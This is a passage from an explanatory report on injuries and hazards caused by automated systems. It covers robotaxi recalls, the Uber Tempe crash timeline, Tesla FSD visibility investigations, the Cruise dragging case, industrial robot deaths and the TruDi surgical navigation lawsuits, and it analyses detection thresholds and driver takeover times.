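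On 20 June 2026, a robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas. Nobody had put out traffic cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it back out, and firefighters then coned off two of the three lanes. Zoox described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes.

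The car was empty and Zoox identified no injuries, so this was only a hazard. It looks like a robustness failure, since the same cars handle clear streets every day. Zoox reported finding no other event of this kind. But the recall covered only 105 cars, and their routes pass few burning buildings, so one event is weak evidence of how often the cars would fail if they encountered smoke more often. Zoox released new software to all 105 cars on 15 July.

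Reduced visibility is a wider problem. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a federal investigation into how Tesla's self-driving software handles it.

### Classification, tracking and prediction: the death in Tempe

An error can also begin after the sensors have done their job. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software is long out of use, but NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed its output in fractions of a second. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

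| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None that crosses the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
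| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. This error became dangerous because of how the system tracked and predicted movement. The error alone need not have been fatal, because a car should also avoid a bicycle or an unknown object.

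Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no direction or speed, so the software treated Herzberg as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to collect several positions, it combined them with a typical goal for that type of object. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. Herzberg was walking across the lanes, but the software kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

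The NTSB found that Uber's design also did not account for jaywalking. The software did not assign a goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. If it continually classified them as pedestrians, it could still use their movement to predict that they would cross. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times by then, but those trips may have included very few encounters with people crossing at night with a bicycle.

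At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around what it registered as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, that path was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this pause to prevent false alarms from triggering extreme manoeuvres, and to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. When the pause ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. The design did not allow maximum braking just to soften a crash, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

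Under those braking limits, the system could slow the car by at most 7 m/s² and increase its deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It still had about 48 metres, enough to stop, when the system first predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane, but only about 22 when the system registered an emergency. Even without the one-second pause, braking within the limits would then have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

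Tempe police calculated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 *g* on that road, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly, which real brakes cannot do. Braking harder than the limits allowed might not have prevented the collision, but it could have greatly reduced the car's speed at impact.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She was looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, weak state oversight, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated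 driving, which removed another chance to catch the error.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is plausible, since the radar detected her earlier than that. But this is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied, so it is weaker evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

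### Losing track and guessing wrong

More recent robotaxis have also had trouble keeping track of people. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the collision. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a stopped or barely moving car could lose track of someone lying at certain points beside it and drive off. Driving off in that situation could seriously injure the person. In 2023, a robotaxi from another company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

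A self-driving car can also stop following an instruction when it loses sight of the person who gave it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after one of its cars followed a police officer's directions, then collided with another vehicle when something briefly hid the officer. A summary of Waymo's filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May. By that account, the officer signalled the car to stop, cross-traffic then blocked the view, and the car moved into an intersection that appeared clear. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report of what is probably the same crash, which happened at 8 mph in Austin, Texas, and caused property damage but no reported injury. A human driver would assume that the order to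 stop still applied while traffic hid the officer. The car's software needs some equivalent, such as a rule that keeps the order in force until an officer cancels it.

A self-driving vehicle can track another car correctly and still mispredict its movement. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. Zoox described the defect that led to its recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). When a car edges out of a driveway and then stops, a robotaxi travelling above 40 mph may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will keep going. The robotaxi then plans its path around that predicted movement and has too little time to correct the plan when the car stays put.

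This is a calibration problem. If the software had given a 60% chance that the other car would pull out and a 40% chance that it would stop, a cautious planner could have slowed down and prepared for both. A 99% prediction leaves little reason to prepare for the alternative. The speed also matters because, under the stopping formula, the braking distance at 45 mph is more than twice that at 30 mph.

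### Planning: the car that slowed down and drove into the flood

Waymo recalled almost 3,800 robotaxis after one detected floodwater but drove into it. During heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026, the car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt because the car was empty, but a passenger could have drowned.

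In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow down but not stop for floodwater on higher-speed roads, but did not explain why the software behaved that way. One possible reason is that most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stops in a fast lane for every large puddle could cause a rear-end crash. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle but inadequate if the water may be deep, because a flood can carry off even a slow car.

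On the day of the accident, Waymo took a first step by using weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The restrictions covered all 3,791 recalled vehicles. They can work well when forecasts and maps identify the danger, but a flood in an unexpected place would still expose the original weakness. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

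### Recognition and priority: closed freeways

Waymo's construction-zone recall involved cars that both failed to recognise a scene and misjudged which danger mattered most. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

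The company gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, if a car detects a hazard in its own lane and a row of cones beside it, software that treats the closed lane as merely undesirable may steer between the cones, which is much more dangerous if workers are standing there. The software in Waymo's school-bus recall had a similar weakness, because its rule about not blocking a bus overrode the need to stay stopped.

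The filing mentions no collision or injury in any of the 13 cases, but the hazards were potentially severe because road workers have little protection from a car at freeway speed. In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo's robotaxis continued to have closed-lane incidents after the update. AutoSpies' summary of a new recall in November lists eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these either. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, California barred the robotaxis from the state's freeways, and its motor-vehicle department called the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving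 across the US while it worked on another remedy.

Like the school-bus fix, the June update may have made the incidents rarer without ending them. But after two rounds of changes in a few months, the behaviour was still not rare enough for California. This weakness can persist alongside a good overall record, such as the one IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports, because construction zones make up only a small part of a robotaxi's driving.

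Some injuries cannot yet be assigned to any step in the loop. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The student reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the NTSB, which had not determined the cause. The software may have misread the scene, or it may have read it correctly and the child appeared too late for any car to stop.

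### Braking for a danger that is not there

When a car brakes suddenly for a hazard that isn't there, people inside may suffer whiplash, and a motorcyclist following it may be injured if they can't stop in time.

The best evidence of injuries to people outside the car comes from a US investigation of Zoox. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) describes two collisions in which a Zoox car had braked for a road user whose front end was level with or behind its own. People behind the car would have had no reason to expect the braking. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) lists two situations that triggered it: a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind, and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. In these situations the sensors had correctly detected people, but the software wrongly predicted a collision.

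The regulator NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the cars' hard braking contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Three of the collisions caused an injury. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles.

Test drivers who supervise the cars have also been hurt. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury data it had obtained from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator. The data included at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026). The injuries included sprains and whiplash. Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, and one driver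 in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

Not all of the 24 injuries came from false braking, however. Richman describes a Waymo car that braked hard after detecting children in its path, leaving the test driver off work for 175 days. If the children were really there, braking was probably right, because it avoided a worse injury. In another case, a car unexpectedly reversed, and the spinning steering wheel caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Engadget reports that sudden braking was the most common cause and that the cars often braked for "phantom debris", so false positives seem to account for many of the cases.

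The total could be too low, because OSHA requires employers to report only some injuries. Calculating an injury rate would also require the number of hours or miles the drivers drove. Test drivers may not be typical of passengers, since they ride in cars running unfinished software and keep their hands near a wheel that can move by itself.

NHTSA closed its investigation of Zoox in March 2025, partly because Zoox had presented data showing that a software update had resolved the hard-braking incidents. Yet Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. Both accounts could be accurate if the update fixed the situations NHTSA examined but later software or other situations still caused false braking. One Zoox employee also attributed some abrupt stops to the whole system shutting down, which would be a fault in the fallback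 rather than a misreading of the road.

### Why a lower threshold cannot fix both errors

A detector typically gives each possible obstacle a score, and the car brakes if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real obstacles but also makes the car brake for more shadows, plastic bags and reflections. Raising it has the opposite effect.

Suppose a fleet's sensors detect a million ambiguous objects a year, of which 1,000 are real obstacles. These figures are invented.

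| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles missed | 5%, or 50 | 1%, or 10 |
| Harmless objects that cause braking | 0.1%, or about 1,000 | 1%, or about 10,000 |
| Injuries if 1 missed obstacle in 10 causes one | 5 | 1 |
| Injuries if 1 false braking in 1,000 causes one | 1 | 10 |
| Total injuries | 6 | 11 |

The lower threshold prevents four injuries but causes nine others, because harmless objects far outnumber real hazards. If only 1 false braking in 10,000 caused an injury, the total would instead fall from about 5 to 2. The developer therefore needs to know both how accurate the detector is and how dangerous false braking is. The developer also needs to consider how severe the injuries are, since it could reasonably accept several sprains to prevent one death.

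If $p$ is the probability that an obstacle is real, braking makes sense when the expected harm of driving on is greater than the expected harm of stopping for nothing:

$$p \times \text{harm of a miss} > (1-p) \times \text{harm of false braking}$$

If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 99 times as harmful as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the probability that a pedestrian is ahead exceeds 1%. A motorcycle close behind makes unnecessary braking more harmful, so the threshold should rise. This calculation works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If the software gives a real pedestrian a probability of 0.1%, the car will not brake.

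Uber's one-second pause was meant to reduce false braking by waiting for more evidence, but it left the car less distance to stop. A car can instead respond in proportion to the risk, as Waymo's June update did by slowing the car when it might be in a construction zone. Slowing gives the car more time to react and reduces the force of any crash, but a partial response can fail when the only safe choice is to stop, as in the San Antonio flood. To reduce both false braking and missed obstacles, developers need sensors and models that more reliably distinguish real obstacles from harmless objects.

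### Robots that hit people without any learned model

Many robot injuries involve conventional automation, in which a machine repeats programmed movements with simple sensors or none. A robot arm of this kind can kill because it does not detect people at all. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 robot-related deaths in US workplaces between 1992 and 2017 in a 2023 study. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the fatal blows happened during maintenance.

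People can easily mistake an accident involving a robot without AI for an AI failure. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea grabbed a man who had come to check that it was working and crushed him to death against a conveyor belt. Police told the Associated Press that the machine was not an AI robot and simply moved boxes onto pallets, though many headlines reported that it had mistaken the man for a box of vegetables. Security footage showed him near the robot holding a box, which might have triggered its box sensor. Police thought at that stage that human error was the more likely cause. If their account is right, the sensor may have detected the box correctly, and the man died because nothing stopped the arm when a person was within reach.

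In a lawsuit that became public in 2025, robotics technician Peter Hinterdobler alleged that an industrial arm made by FANUC knocked him unconscious at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, in July 2023. He said he was helping a colleague take the robot apart when the arm struck him. The allegation describes the sudden release of a heavy arm during maintenance, so even if true, it is not evidence that a learned model misread anything.

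Like self-driving cars, delivery robots on pavements have to move among people whose paths they cannot control. In 2024, 404 Media reported that a Starship Technologies robot had knocked down and injured an employee at Arizona State University. Starship uses neural networks to detect objects, so a learned model was probably part of the system. The collision alone does not show whether the robot failed to detect the employee, predicted her movement wrongly or chose a bad path. Finding out would require a timeline like the one the NTSB compiled for the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe.

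## When the system does not notice that it is failing, or hands over too late

A system that misreads its surroundings can still avoid injuring anyone if its fallback works. For that, the system has to detect that it is failing and choose an action that is safe in that situation. If the action depends on a person, they also need enough time to carry it out.

A failure at any of these points leaves the original error uncaught. In a hypothetical example, a car detects 90% of the situations it cannot handle, responds suitably in 90% of those, and gives its driver enough time in 90% of what remains. The fallback then works in only about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

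### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust can degrade the cameras' view, so Tesla added software to detect when this happens and alert the driver.

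NHTSA has been investigating that software since October 2024, after four reported crashes. In March 2026, it began an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, the second stage of a defect investigation. By then it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

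Part of the difficulty is that the software has to judge the quality of the cameras' view from that same view. An image with no car in it could show an empty road or a car hidden by dust. Radar could distinguish the two, because it would detect the hidden car. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency's July letter to Tesla, describes that document as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

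Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, and began developing an update to the detection software the day after reporting it. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and Tesla claimed no effect on the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if that is right, better processing of bright images can't recover light that fog or dust has blocked.

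In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime, which may have made the alert easier to miss. NHTSA has asked why. Tesla may have made the change because drivers were getting too many unnecessary warnings. If so, it faced the same trade-off between false positives and false negatives as in setting a braking threshold. NHTSA has also asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility made the software miss more real dangers.

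The investigation has raised concerns but has not yet established a defect. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer most of the letter's 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until 23 September for eight of them, including those on driver alerts and the details of each crash. NHTSA is also examining six newer incidents. The crash rate per mile in poor visibility is unknown, and the count of nine may be too low, because Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

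### How many seconds a driver needs

At 65 mph, a car covers about 58 metres in two seconds. It needs about 60 metres to stop at 7 m/s², by the stopping formula in the previous section, even if the brakes come on at once. A warning two seconds before a stationary obstacle is therefore slightly too late for the car to stop in time. A driver who takes one second to brake hits the obstacle at about 47 mph, and one who takes two seconds hits it at full speed.

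Dividing the stopping distance by the car's speed gives the minimum warning time for a full stop:

$$t_{\text{warning}} = t_{\text{takeover}} + \frac{v}{2a}$$

At 65 mph, the last term is about 2.1 seconds. The first term depends on the driver and has varied widely in experiments. In a study Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, 26 people drove an automated car in a simulator at 70 mph and took back control when prompted. The median time to take control was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds.

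Those drivers were in no immediate danger, so they had no reason to hurry. People respond faster but less well in an emergency. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues gave simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. The drivers with less notice decided sooner but generally handled the takeover less well. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that the average takeover time was under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or other device, and less time if the request to take over came with a sound or vibration. Tesla's removal of the chime therefore looks unwise, though the studies did not test Tesla's alert.

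At 65 mph, a driver who needs six seconds to take over would need a warning about eight seconds, or 235 metres, before reaching a stopped vehicle to be able to brake in time. If fog limits the cameras' view to 100 metres, the car cannot detect the vehicle until it is less than three and a half seconds away. A warning about the vehicle would come too late however well the detector worked, so the car has to warn the driver about the fog or slow down. It would have to slow to about 32 mph for the driver to take over in six seconds and stop within 100 metres.

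In most takeover experiments, the car allows people to look away, whereas an FSD driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. An attentive driver can see fog and start braking before the car sends an alert. In the July letter, however, NHTSA wrote that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicated the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening.

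NHTSA also asked Tesla whether its public statements overstated what FSD can do. When someone wrote online that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website states that drivers must supervise FSD, but in a footnote in smaller print. In earlier correspondence, NHTSA had objected to a function that could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. Drowsy drivers are probably among the slowest to take over when FSD fails.

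### The driver who dropped his phone

The best-known court case about an inattentive Tesla driver involves Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

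Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot had three design defects. It had no geofencing, which would have prevented McGee from using it on that road. It monitored his attention by his hands on the wheel, without using a camera to check where he was looking. Its automatic emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's lane, and the SUV was off the road. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. McGee testified that he had thought the car would brake if something was in the way.

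Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone in a motion to overturn the verdict. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he drove through a stop sign while feeling around for his phone. Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver pressed the accelerator. It also pointed out that McGee had neither read nor followed its warnings and had admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

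The accelerator is a strong answer to the claim about emergency braking, since a driver can override the brakes by pressing it, but it is a weaker answer to the other two claims. Geofencing would have kept Autopilot off before McGee reached for his phone, and closer monitoring might have taught him earlier that he had to keep watching. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* mentions that he had repeatedly triggered Autopilot's warnings for inattention. This helps both sides, because Tesla had warned him, but its system also had evidence from those warnings that he was a poor fallback. Nobody can know whether McGee would have kept his eyes on the road in a car without Autopilot, and many drivers in ordinary cars do not.

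In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned most of the blame to McGee, who had already settled. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the breakdown as $19.5 million to the estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

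Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported the plaintiffs' position that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that its defects led to the crash. On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, Curley, 2026).

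### The robotaxi that moved when it should have stayed still

A fallback can also injure someone when the system reacts promptly but chooses the wrong action. On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against the signal when a human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

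Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used Exponent's report to reconstruct the sequence:

| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her, and afterwards classifies her only intermittently |
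| −0.78 | She enters its lane 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes it enter a degraded mode and begin to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian entirely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It did not send a braking command for another half a second. Before that, it had sensor data on both her and the Nissan. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility.

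The car pulled over because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. After a minor scrape, a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash, so moving to the kerb is sensible. Engineers call the resulting stable stop a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that this name overstates its safety, because the risk is not guaranteed to be minimal. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have stayed where it was. Exponent also found that the software had failed to identify that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

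The car's side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Two seconds into the manoeuvre, a front wheel began spinning because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software registered the wheel slip as a problem with the car's own motion and slowed it to a stop, without recognising that a person was underneath. This second fallback probably spared her a worse injury, since the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

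Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, which makes this another case of what ISO calls a functional insufficiency. The software started moving the car again after one-twentieth of a second. Exponent acknowledged in its report that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. If it had waited a few seconds, they could have looked before it moved. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also says that waiting for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian could have avoided the dragging entirely. Waiting would not have prevented the first two impacts, and no published timeline can show which of her injuries came from the Nissan, the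 Cruise car's first impact or the dragging.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November, after California had suspended the company's permit for driverless cars. It told NHTSA that after some collisions its software could make a car pull out of traffic when it should stay still, particularly if a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) released, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the crash. But in those briefings Cruise relied on a video and did not point out the dragging.

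A Waymo car handled the same choice better in Santa Monica in January 2026, when it struck the student mentioned in the previous section. It braked and stayed stopped in its lane. A remote worker called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

### When the person who helps is wrong

On 12 January, eleven days before the Santa Monica collision, remote help made another Waymo car behave more dangerously. At 7:55 on a clear morning in Austin, Texas, the car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. It then sent a question to remote assistance: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out.

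Nobody crashed, so this was a hazard rather than an injury. The software correctly stopped and requested help with a scene it could not interpret confidently, but the agent gave a wrong answer and the Waymo passed the stopped bus. Land Line does not explain the agent's mistake, which could have come from a poor image, a hurried glance or a misunderstanding of the question. Human drivers at the scene also passed the bus, and six vehicles did so in total, including the Waymo.

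As with braking, a wrong "no" is much worse than a wrong "yes", because it may lead the car to hit a child, while a wrong "yes" delays the car for a minute. A safer design would therefore require stronger evidence to go than to stay, such as a second agent's agreement or a clear view of the retracted stop arms. The corrected software from Waymo's school-bus recall was already meant to give priority to staying stopped, but a rule like that offers little protection if one wrong answer can keep the car from applying it.

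### When stopping creates the hazard

Stopping and waiting for help would have been right in San Francisco in 2023 and in Austin in January 2026. But a stopped car can block an ambulance, and when many cars stop at once they may all need help from the same people. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stood still at intersections where the traffic lights were out. They caused major traffic jams, and some blocked emergency vehicles, Legal Reader reports.

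Waymo said after the blackout that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm the situation first. The blackout caused a surge of these requests, and the answers came too slowly. Each request was a reasonable precaution on its own, and the company could easily have answered a few at a time.

Remote help can run out quickly when many cars need it at once. In a hypothetical fleet, 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute. Two people can handle the resulting 100 minutes of work an hour. If a blackout makes every car ask once every five minutes, the work rises to 12,000 minutes an hour, and the company needs 200 people. A test with one car at one dark intersection would not reveal this problem. Robotaxis across a fleet in Wuhan, China, have also stopped. Any fallback that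 relies on a shared resource, such as a mobile network or a control centre, can fail for every car at the same time.

No one has shown that the San Francisco stoppage injured anyone, but stopped cars can endanger patients by delaying ambulances. Legal Reader mentions an earlier case in which a Cruise car delayed an ambulance carrying a man hit by a bus. He later died, though investigators concluded that the robotaxi was not at fault. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Local police had trained for this and moved the car without much delay.

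## Medical devices and clinical software that mislead clinicians

Most AI in medicine gives a clinician information, such as the position of an instrument, an alert about a heartbeat, a label on a scan or a line in a medical record, and the clinician decides what to do. The clinician is the safeguard against the system's errors, as the driver is in a car with driver assistance. An error injures a patient only if the clinician acts on wrong information, or does nothing because an alert never came.

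That safeguard works best when the clinician has another way to check what the system reports. A radiologist can look again at a scan that software has mislabelled. A surgeon working deep inside a patient's sinuses can see much less, and a cardiologist can't review an irregular heartbeat that a monitor never reported.

### A navigation system for sinus surgery

The sinuses lie close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood. Surgeons who operate there often use a navigation system that shows the tip of an instrument on a scan of the patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, sold one such system, the TruDi Navigation System.

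TruDi uses a magnetic field to locate the instrument, according to a copy of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance summary published by Innolitics. A pad generates the field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the software calculates the tip's position from that current. A tracker on the patient's forehead compensates for head movement. The surgical team has to align the scan with the patient's head. If the instrument is badly calibrated or the scan is poorly aligned, the screen can show the tip in the wrong place.

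In 2021, Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. Its launch announcement, carried by PR Newswire (2022), named two features, TruSeg and TruPath, for planning and navigation. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy on the scan and calculates the shortest valid route between two points the surgeon chooses.

TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Reports from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 people. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds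 the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. A surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. In June 2022, a surgeon operated on Erin Ralph, using a small inflatable balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell, according to a fundraising appeal. More than a year afterwards, she said she still had trouble walking without a brace. Donna Fernihough alleges that one of her carotid arteries "blew" during a similar operation in May 2023. She also claims that Acclarent rushed the new technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it.

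Reuters could not verify these allegations, and a court order keeps some of the supporting material secret. The same surgeon performed both operations and was a paid consultant for Acclarent, so the two strokes are not independent evidence about the device.

Acclarent denied the allegations in both lawsuits, which were still pending in February 2026, and said it had only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong. It also said that no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI to any alleged injury. Integra is right that the reports cannot establish that the device caused an injury, but they cannot rule it out either.

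### Why the jump in reports does not establish cause

An increase from 8 reports to at least 100 looks damning. But the number of reports depends on more than how dangerous the device is:

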